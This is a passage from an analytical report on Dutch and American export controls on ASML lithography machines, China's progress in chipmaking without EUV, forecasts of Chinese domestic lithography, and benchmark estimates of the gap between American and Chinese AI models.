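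Schreinemacher announced the new controls to parliament on 8 March 2023, citing national security, according to the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The government published the rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. It rests on an article of EU law that lets member states control exports of goods outside the common EU list for reasons of public security. The Netherlands thus already had the kind of independent power that the American AI commission had urged allies to adopt in 2021.

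The rule does not mention China. It requires a licence to export certain equipment from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the EU. A DUV machine falls under it if it meets three conditions:

- Its wavelength is 193 nanometres or longer.
- It can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller.
- Its overlay is 1.50 nanometres or better. (The overlay figure here is for two layers that the same machine prints.)

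The second condition sets a 45-nanometre limit on resolution, calculated with the formula given earlier and a k1 of 0.25. An immersion machine comes out at 35.7 nanometres and meets the condition. A DUV machine without water, with an aperture of 0.93, comes out at 51.9 and does not. The common EU list has the same limit but sets k1 at 0.35, so an immersion machine comes out at 50 nanometres and does not meet it. The Dutch covered immersion machines by lowering k1, then used overlay to limit the controls to the best of them, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

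The rule also covers the membranes that protect EUV masks and some equipment for depositing thin films, a speciality of ASML's former parent ASM International. The government expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. It kept the right to revoke a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy, even if the exporter had done nothing wrong.

### The American control on Dutch machines

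The NXT:1980i, an older immersion machine, was not covered by the Dutch restrictions because its overlay of about 1.6 nanometres was a tenth of a nanometre above the limit. With multi-patterning, it can still make advanced chips.

The United States closed this gap itself. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security released *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which took effect for these machines on 17 November. It set a zero de minimis threshold for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, so any American content could bring them under US control. This range began where the Dutch one ended and included ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The need for a zero threshold suggests that the machines' American content was below the usual threshold of 25 per cent.

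This control applied only to machines for making advanced chips, so ASML could still sell an NXT:1980i to a Chinese fab making older types. It also did not apply if the exporting country had the same machines on its own control list. Japan had listed them in July 2023, so Nikon's machines were exempt. In practice the zero threshold was aimed at the Netherlands, and the Dutch government could end it at any time by adopting the same controls.

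### The surge in sales and the revoked licences

The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023, but the government licensed ASML to keep shipping the newly controlled machines until January 2024. Dylan cites reports that 21 DUV machines went to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. The sales figures below are rounded from ASML's annual reports, and the shares of immersion sales come from Dylan.

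| Year | Sales to China, including services | China's share of immersion DUV sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 70% |

Chinese chipmakers had a strong reason to buy before the rules tightened. ASML attributed its sales to China to orders from earlier years, which it was filling while other customers postponed theirs. Both factors probably contributed, but the sales totals can't be used to determine how much each did.

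The surge angered American officials. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023, and one former American official told Dylan that the Dutch commitment had become "garbled or misunderstood". The number of machines also surprised the Dutch government, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink. The government then partly revoked an export licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Dylan dates this to January 2024, but ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), issued on 1 January, describes it as recent, so the decision must have come in 2023. ASML said the revocation affected a small number of customers in China and would not materially change its 2023 results.

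The controls changed which machines ASML could sell to China but did not reduce its total sales there in these years. ASML had warned Chinese customers not to expect the NXT:2000i and later models from 2024 on, which fits CSIS's suggestion that there was an unwritten presumption that export licences would be denied. The immersion machines China bought in 2024 must therefore have been mostly the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

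### The Dutch take licensing back

On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own rule to overlay values above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. The change took effect the next day (Dutch government's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024)). The government expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards. It said it would judge each one separately and that the measure was "not an export ban" (Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024)).

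The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision "for our safety", according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. But the Dutch limits were the same as the American ones from eleven months earlier, so it is hard to believe that the Netherlands arrived at them independently. The immediate effect was that ASML would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, as the company explained in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

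The table shows how the rules worked together over time, using the example of an NXT:1980i, with an overlay of 1.6 nanometres, that ASML wants to ship from the Netherlands to China.

| Date of shipment | Rule that matters | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 September 2023 | No overlay limit | None |
| 1 September to 16 November 2023 | Dutch limit of 1.50 nm, which the machine misses | None |
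| 17 November 2023 to 6 September 2024 | American range of 1.50–2.4 nm, zero threshold | American, if the fab will use it for advanced chips; otherwise none |
| From 7 September 2024 | Dutch range of 1.50–2.40 nm | Dutch, whatever the fab makes |

The Dutch rule took effect on Saturday 7 September, and the American regulations date the Dutch listing to Monday 9 September. The two controls differ more in scope, since the American one covered only advanced production while the Dutch one covers every buyer outside the EU. Exporters therefore need a Dutch licence more often, but the published text contains no information on how often the government refuses one.

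In December 2024 the United States added two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. One covers advanced equipment going to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment going to certain Chinese companies on the Entity List, an American blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that a machine now has enough of a link to American technology if it contains one chip from a factory that depends on American tools. The Bureau found such tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to treat any machine containing a chip as a warning sign.

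If an ASML scanner contains a control chip that a fab in Taiwan made with an American etching machine, the whole scanner has the necessary link to American technology. Every modern lithography machine contains chips, so nearly all such machines could fall under the rules.

The Bureau then exempted most exports from listed allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and from other countries with equivalent controls. A scanner shipped from Veldhoven therefore stayed under Dutch licensing, but the owner of an NXT:1980i already in Taiwan would need an American licence to sell it to one of the blacklisted companies. Washington now claimed authority over almost any lithography machine in the world, but for the time being chose not to use it against the Dutch.

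### How much influence did ASML give the Dutch?

Dylan's interviews are the most direct evidence about the negotiations. Dylan chose to study the talks about immersion DUV machines as a favourable case for the idea that chokepoints bring leverage. If even ASML gave the Dutch government little influence over Washington, governments with weaker chokepoints could expect less. The published account is a preview of a longer paper and does not give the number of interviews.

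The interviews support the view that the Netherlands would not have restricted exports when it did without American pressure. One former American official said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Dutch policy towards China had focused on reducing dependence on imports, and restricting exports put a growing part of ASML's business at risk.

There are signs that the Dutch got something in return for giving in to American pressure. Dutch officials had long complained that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese fabs make up for their lack of EUV. In October 2022, before the Dutch had agreed to anything, the United States restricted its own toolmakers. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, publicly called these restrictions a "down payment", and a former official told Dylan they were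 a bet that the Dutch would agree quickly.

The Dutch also seem to have gained time. Their rule took effect seven months after the January 2023 deal, and ASML kept shipping its best immersion machines for months after that. Even the zero threshold was somewhat useful to the Dutch, because they could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them to act. In September 2024, China's commerce ministry responded to the new Dutch rule by accusing the United States of coercing other countries to preserve its "global hegemony", according to the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips.

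Dylan finds most of this less impressive on closer inspection. The United States would not have restricted its own companies in 2022 unless it expected the controls to hold back Chinese chipmaking, so the controls were at most partly a concession. The US and Dutch governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch rule in advance, so the delay was part of the deal. When ASML used the delay to ship more than the United States had expected, the Dutch government revoked licences.

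The strongest evidence against Dutch leverage is that no former American official named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason the United States did not impose a foreign direct product rule on ASML's machines from the start. When Dylan asked why Washington had held back, officials most often pointed to Biden's commitment to alliances. Some had feared that allies would design American parts out of their machines. One former official described the rule as a "pistol on the table", and several regretted that Washington had not moved faster.

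This finding matters because the Dutch could in theory have threatened to slow deliveries of EUV machines to American and Taiwanese chipmakers. If that possibility had worried anyone in Washington, someone should have mentioned it. The Dutch may still have had some leverage, because they could offer their consent. Grimberg (2026), who works for the Dutch air force, argues in *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Era of Great Power Competition* that the United States cannot run an effective chokepoint against China without its allies. If American officials held back to keep Dutch goodwill, they valued it, and a Dutch government might have used it to bargain.

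How much it was worth is hard to determine from the interviews. Former officials may remember acting out of loyalty to allies when they acted partly to avoid losing those allies' cooperation. That memory flatters them, although their regret at not having pushed harder makes pure self-justification less likely. The Dutch also never made a threat, so nobody in Washington had to decide how to respond to one.

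One negotiation is also limited evidence about ASML. It concerned Dutch sales of immersion DUV machines to China, in a market where Nikon also competes. A dispute over EUV deliveries to the United States would have involved a product with no substitute and done much more harm to both sides. The American government of the time valued alliances highly, and one that valued them less might have used its legal powers sooner. The interviews also provide no evidence about leverage over China, since the Dutch were denying it machines and not asking for anything in return.

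ASML meets the first of Dylan's three conditions for leverage because it is hard to replace. The interviews address the other two, which are that a middle power can hurt the leading power more than itself and that it can survive retaliation. One interviewee said that using ASML as a weapon would require a tolerance for risk that the Dutch had never shown. Another found it hard to imagine the Dutch coming out ahead if the two sides retaliated against each other. Dylan attributes this to what the political economist Susan Strange called structural power, the power to decide how things are done. The United States has this power in chips because it dominates design and is present in nearly every other step, including through the American parts in ASML's machines.

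On this evidence, ASML gave the Dutch some influence over the timing and form of the restrictions, but little over whether to have them. This counts against treating the Netherlands as an independent third player in the race. Its decisions affected China's access to machines, but they followed American policy.

Servicing is the main exception. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but the Dutch resisted pressure to stop ASML from doing so. Christophe Fouquet, who succeeded Wennink in 2024, argued that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, it would no longer know where they were or what their owners used them for (Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*). ASML also had a commercial interest in servicing them.

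The Dutch government could be much stricter under its own rules. They cover the listed machines and the parts and software specially designed for them, so the government could stop many repairs by refusing licences. It has since extended the rules, adding some measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025 (*Klever*, 2025). But *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a ChinaTalk newsletter analysis of the bill now before Congress, says the government still lets ASML service machines in Chinese fabs that the company could no longer sell to those fabs.

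## How far China has got without EUV machines, 2019–2026

ASML still has machines to service in China because Chinese chipmakers bought so many of them. There is no public evidence that any of these is an EUV machine. But Chinese fabs have used immersion DUV machines and multi-patterning to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation, the last that Taiwan's TSMC introduced without EUV. The value of controlling ASML's exports depends on how much further Chinese fabs can advance with DUV and how soon China can build its own lithography machines.

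### How multi-patterning works and what it costs

In a single exposure, an immersion DUV machine can print lines as narrow as about 38 nanometres with gaps of the same width, which puts their centres about 76 nanometres apart. An EUV machine can print lines with centres 38 nanometres apart in one exposure. To match that spacing with immersion DUV, a fab splits alternate lines between two masks. It prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, then prints the second set in the gaps and etches again.

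Another method, self-aligned quadruple patterning, uses thin films to multiply the lines. The fab prints one coarse set of lines, covers them with a film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each. Doing this twice turns every line into four and brings the spacing down to 19 nanometres. Huawei has filed patents for the method, according to Fortune (2026). Alignment matters less because the thickness of the film sets the spacing, but the method only makes long parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them to length.

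Each extra exposure takes machine time and requires another round of coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and JP Morgan estimates that each one takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package. Tom's Hardware, which cites the estimate, says similar processes at TSMC take about three months. Multi-patterning can't explain the whole difference, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre process used it too.

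Alignment errors also build up. The NXT:1980Di, the older ASML machine that China could buy most freely, has an overlay (alignment error) of about 1.6 nanometres. If two exposures are each off by that much independently, the typical error between them is 1.6 × √2, or 2.3 nanometres. That is 12 per cent of the final gap between lines in the example above, which is about 19 nanometres.

Every step can also ruin some of the chips. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a chip with ten dense layers, and count each exposure and its etching as one step. If the same share of chips survives every step, then:

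share of working chips = (share surviving one step)^(number of steps)

| Exposures per dense layer | Steps | Working chips if 99% survive each step | Working chips if 98% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (EUV) | 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 82% | 67% |
| 4 | 40 | 67% | 45% |

Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and a small chip has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each step, a chip with four times the area has a chance of 0.99^4, or about 96 per cent. After 40 steps, 67 per cent of the small chips work but only 20 per cent of the large ones. AI chips are several times larger than phone chips, so a process that is good enough for phones may be far too wasteful for AI.

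### Phone chips, AI chips and memory

Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin processors since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. This scale suggests that China can make chips without EUV commercially as well as in the laboratory. But American Affairs reports that SMIC has been under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing ASML's DUV machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields.

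SMIC has also been trying to reach the 5-nanometre generation, apparently without a viable yield so far, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips. CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, estimates that China is three to five years behind TSMC in making logic chips. That is closer to the time SMIC took to follow TSMC to 7 nanometres than to the gap in 2026, which is eight years if 7 nanometres is still SMIC's best workable process.

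SMIC has been adding capacity all the same. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis called its estimate conservative and expected that SMIC's capacity would no longer limit Ascend production.

SemiAnalysis put Ascend shipments at about 507,000 chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. These figures are poor evidence of what Chinese fabs can do, because Huawei had got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) made by TSMC in Taiwan. According to The Decoder, which reports these estimates, analysts in 2025 expected the stock to run out within nine months. That makes 2026 the first year in which Ascend output depends mainly on Chinese manufacturing.

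Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including some already in its inventory, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That would be enough for about 800,000 of its two-die Ascend 910C chips, or up to 1.6 million single-die chips. Some of the dies may again have been made in Taiwan.

Huawei's new Ascend 950PR chip performs 2 petaflops, or 2 quadrillion operations a second, on 4-bit numbers and has 128 gigabytes of memory, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia rates its B300, released in 2025, at around 15 petaflops, and that chip has 288 gigabytes. It would therefore take seven or eight 950PRs to match one B300's speed on 4-bit numbers. The 950PR is designed for the first stage of answering a prompt, when a model processes the input, so the ratio would be different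 for other kinds of work.

Memory may hold Huawei back more than logic chips do. SemiAnalysis considered high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck in 2025. Huawei has since developed its own with the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* says the version planned for Huawei's 950PR chip will run at up to 1.6 terabytes a second, about a fifth of the speed of the memory in Nvidia's B300. CEIAS puts CXMT three to four years behind the global leaders, and it is unclear how fast the company can increase production.

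At an event in September 2026, Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei can evidently design chips faster than Chinese factories can make them in the quantities needed.

### What the stockpiled machines can do

SMIC's advanced production depends on foreign lithography machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML DUV machines stockpiled before export restrictions took effect, not to a breakthrough in Chinese equipment. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. Purchases surged during this period, both before and while the Netherlands tightened its export controls.

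A stockpile of machines lasts longer than a stockpile of chips because a maintained machine keeps printing chips for many years, but the size of the stockpile still limits growth. To add advanced capacity, a chipmaker has to use its machines more efficiently, move some from older products, or get new ones from ASML or a Chinese supplier. It also needs parts and repairs, which is why the American proposal to ban servicing matters.

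Old machines are also a source of parts and knowledge. Chinese engineers can take them apart to learn how ASML and its suppliers solved particular problems, some of which are common to DUV and EUV machines.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country.

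The Chinese prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The team failed to match ASML's compact design and made theirs many times larger to increase its power. The prototype contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines, parts bought second-hand through intermediaries, and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Its main weakness is its optics, because Chinese researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

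The Chinese government wants its EUV prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Producing working chips would still not make the prototype a commercial machine. ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV machines until 2019.

Senior Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source. The company says 90 per cent of the light source's components are Chinese and that it will be ready for the market in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives the prototype's power as 15 watts.

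ASML's first machines for volume production had sources of around 250 watts. Since less than 3 per cent of EUV light survives reflection off ten mirrors, a 15-watt source would deliver under half a watt to the wafer. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks such announcements may be meant partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also quotes a Seoul National University academic who sees a domestic motive, because state-funded projects need results to show.

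In March 2025, Chinese media reported that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source ever confirmed this, according to a Tom's Hardware review of China's lithography plans. Tsinghua University is pursuing a different light source based on a particle accelerator, which would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around, but this remains an academic project.

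### Did an EUV machine reach China?

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML executives in several meetings that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine" (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

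The US government has published no evidence. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked if it had any, and officials who anonymously accused ASML of acting in bad faith declined to support the accusation, saying the information was sensitive. ASML argues that a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing could hardly be moved or run without the company noticing. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reports that the rumour met with ridicule.

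ASML's practical argument is strong against the claim that a complete, working machine is in China, but weaker against the possibility that parts got there. ASML's statement covers what ASML itself shipped, while Reuters described intermediaries buying parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets. American intelligence about such parts, or about the Shenzhen prototype, could have led officials to suspect a whole machine. That is speculation, but it fits both ASML's denial and the Reuters report.

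### Chinese immersion DUV machines

The news that most alarmed European investors in 2026 was about immersion DUV machines, the older technology. On 27 July The Information, an American technology publication, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making them. It planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and for CXMT. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which two state-owned shareholders set up in 2023 (The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026)).

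ASML's shares fell by more than 8 per cent at one point in New York. China Money Network's *China's Chip Tool Push Reveals ASML's Struggle Amid US-China Tech Standoff* (2026) estimates that the report cut the company's market value by more than 60 billion euros. Shares in two other Dutch makers of chip equipment, Besi and ASM International, also fell sharply, according to NL Times' *ASML stocks fall after reports of China producing advanced chip machines* (2026).

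Investors had reason to worry, since China is still a large customer for ASML's DUV machines. It accounted for about 16 per cent of the company's net sales in the first half of 2026. But five or even 20 Chinese machines are few compared with the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, and the first ones are still unproven. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that mass production depends on yield, overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in Liu (2026), *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, that delivering a machine is much easier than keeping it running all day for a year. The analysts in that article thought American policy was a greater danger to ASML than China's DUV progress.

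Reports since then differ on the numbers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines. In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 machines by the end of the year for Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with links to Huawei. The two figures may be overlapping counts of one programme. Reuters' source said that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, and records show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address.

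SMIC and Huawei are testing Yuliangsheng's machine on chips simpler than the AI processors China ultimately wants it to make. The machine reportedly uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) reports that industry sources told the Financial Times such lenses could come from the second-hand market. If so, the supply of used lenses limits how many machines Yuliangsheng can build. Huawei is investing in Chinese makers of lenses and light sources to remove that limit. A Bernstein analyst quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, describes Huawei's role as project management for the whole effort.

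China is also weak in chemicals. According to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines need. Even a fully Chinese machine would still depend on Japan for this coating, which goes on every wafer.

### Delay or acceleration?

Supporters of the controls can point to SMIC, which still struggles to move beyond a chip generation that TSMC reached in 2018. Three people with knowledge of the Shenzhen project, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' effect, told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips.

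Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese equipment makers the customers they had lacked. Before 2022, the memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers. It is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Chinese fabs long avoided domestic lithography machines in particular. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker "has ever dared to activate such a machine", but in 2025 SMIC was testing one.

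The timing partly supports the critics. China began its drive to recruit foreign chip experts in 2019, the year the Dutch stopped EUV exports. Huawei turned to domestic equipment after losing access to TSMC in 2020, and SiCarrier, the parent company of Yuliangsheng, was founded in 2021. But China wanted to make its own lithography machines before the controls. It founded SMEE in 2002 to build DUV machines, and its *Made in China 2025* plan made domestic EUV a goal in 2015. The controls seem to have made chipmakers more willing to put up with worse machines.

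Both arguments can be right because one is about when China gets advanced chips and the other is about when it gets its own chipmaking machines. The dates below are invented to show the difference.

| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| China makes chips with EUV from | 2021, on ASML machines | 2037, on Chinese machines |
| China makes commercial EUV machines from | 2045 | 2037 |

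In this example, the controls delay Chinese EUV chips by 16 years and end ASML's monopoly eight years early. The US government might consider that a success, especially if it expects the most important years of AI development to fall before 2037. ASML and the Dutch government would have lost sales in the meantime and would face a competitor sooner. The United States and the Netherlands can therefore have different interests even if they agree on every fact.

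Nobody can observe how China's chipmaking equipment industry would have developed without export controls, but some evidence would help to estimate it. If Chinese fabs choose domestic lithography machines even where they can still easily buy from ASML, government policy or better machines must be driving the change. If they use domestic machines only where controls have cut them off, critics have a stronger case that the controls are driving it. Comparing Chinese toolmakers' growth in restricted and unrestricted types of equipment would also help. Similar growth in both would suggest that Chinese tools would have replaced foreign ones even without the controls.

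China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 14 per cent in the second. Export controls, Chinese competition, earlier stockpiling and booming orders from other customers could each have caused the fall, so it can't establish how far China has got without EUV machines.

### How long the monopoly could last

The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines might enter large-scale commercial use. One method starts from the year China began and adds the time the global industry needed. The other matches the best Chinese prototype of 2025 to an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML took to get from that machine to large-scale commercial use.

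| Chinese machine | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | Industry history | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | Matching machines | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | Industry history | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | Matching machines | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

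These are starting points drawn from a single company. China could be faster because it knows which approach works. ASML, for example, tried xenon in its light source before turning to tin. China also has former ASML staff, stolen or second-hand technology, and a state fund that is looking to invest $48 billion in chips and explicitly targets lithography. It could be slower because its optics and laser suppliers have less experience than Zeiss and Trumpf had, and because ASML perfected EUV with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, the world's best chipmakers.

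The bank UBS is more optimistic about Chinese DUV than the AI Futures Project is. It expects high-volume production of immersion machines within two to five years, between 2028 and 2031, but considers EUV unlikely within a decade. The two forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones, since a machine can sell well for 28-nanometre chips long before it is precise enough for 7-nanometre ones. UBS compares China's position to ASML's in about 2004, roughly 15 years before mass production with EUV. At ASML's pace, China would reach that stage in about 2041.

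Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Commercial EUV machines could come much later, since the AI Futures Project notes that ASML's own could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which points to 2034 to 2039, though he has a commercial interest in the answer.

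People who think the controls bought time can cite forecasts that ASML's EUV monopoly will last into the late 2030s. Those who think the controls backfired can cite the 2030 target for working chips in Shenzhen, but producing a few working chips would not mean that Chinese fabs could buy Chinese-made EUV machines in quantity. The dispute over immersion DUV concerns a much shorter period, and a Dutch or American threat to withhold those machines could become much less effective by the early 2030s.

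AI makes all these dates less certain. ASML developed EUV without AI systems that could write control software, improve simulations or help plan experiments, and Chinese engineers now have such systems. AI may shorten some parts of the work far more than others, because polishing mirrors and running test wafers will still take time.

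## How far apart American and Chinese AI are, 2025–2026

Chinese companies have come close to the best American models even though advanced chips are scarce in China. Many people outside the industry first noticed this after DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first such models four months earlier and kept their parameters secret. DeepSeek made R1 open-weight, so anyone could download and run it.

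### What people concluded from R1

A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost 600 billion dollars. No company had ever lost so much in a day on the US stock market, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Commentators concluded that China had caught up, that good AI no longer needed huge numbers of chips, and that American export controls had failed.

China had not quite caught up. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into one score for each model. R1 scored 139, while OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, scored 143.

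The claim about chips was partly right. Epoch AI's estimates imply that xAI trained Grok 3 with almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for R1, though Grok 3 came out a month later and scored about the same. R1 had the advantage of reasoning, which shifts some of the computing from training to answering. American companies could be efficient too, since Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat both models with about a tenth of Grok 3's training compute. The widely reported cost of under 6 million dollars covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left out research, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

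Cheaper AI did not reduce demand for chips. By June 2026 the industry was making AI chips at close to maximum capacity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's compute and was two years behind as a result (Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). He had a reason to stress the shortage, because investors would pay for more chips.

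R1 was also weak evidence against the export controls. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 American rules. Nvidia could no longer sell these chips to China after the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. The model therefore showed what a Chinese company could do with good Nvidia chips it had bought legally.

The belief that Chinese open-weight models would be serious competitors has held up best. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to release their weights. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had become the best in China, and took this as a sign of growing depth in Chinese AI.

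### Epoch AI's estimate in months

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

A gap in points can also be turned into months. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, Epoch AI estimates, so:

lag in months = gap in points / 14 × 12

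At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points, or about seven and a half months.

The size of the lag depends on how it is defined, because companies release models in jumps. R1 scores between OpenAI's o1-mini, which was released in September 2024 and scored 137, and o1, which was released that December. R1 came out four months after o1-mini and one month after o1, so its lag could be given as either four months or one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines. The scores are also uncertain. The plausible range for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153, a difference equal to almost a year of progress.

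In 2026 the lag seems to have shrunk in months. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is a rough guide to the national gap, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. But the average difference in ability was still 8 points, equal to seven months of progress at the old pace. The frontier must have moved faster than before, or in larger jumps, so a developer can be fewer months behind and still about as far behind in ability.

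### What American government tests found

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests foreign models. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

The centre borrows a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

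chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The centre then converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

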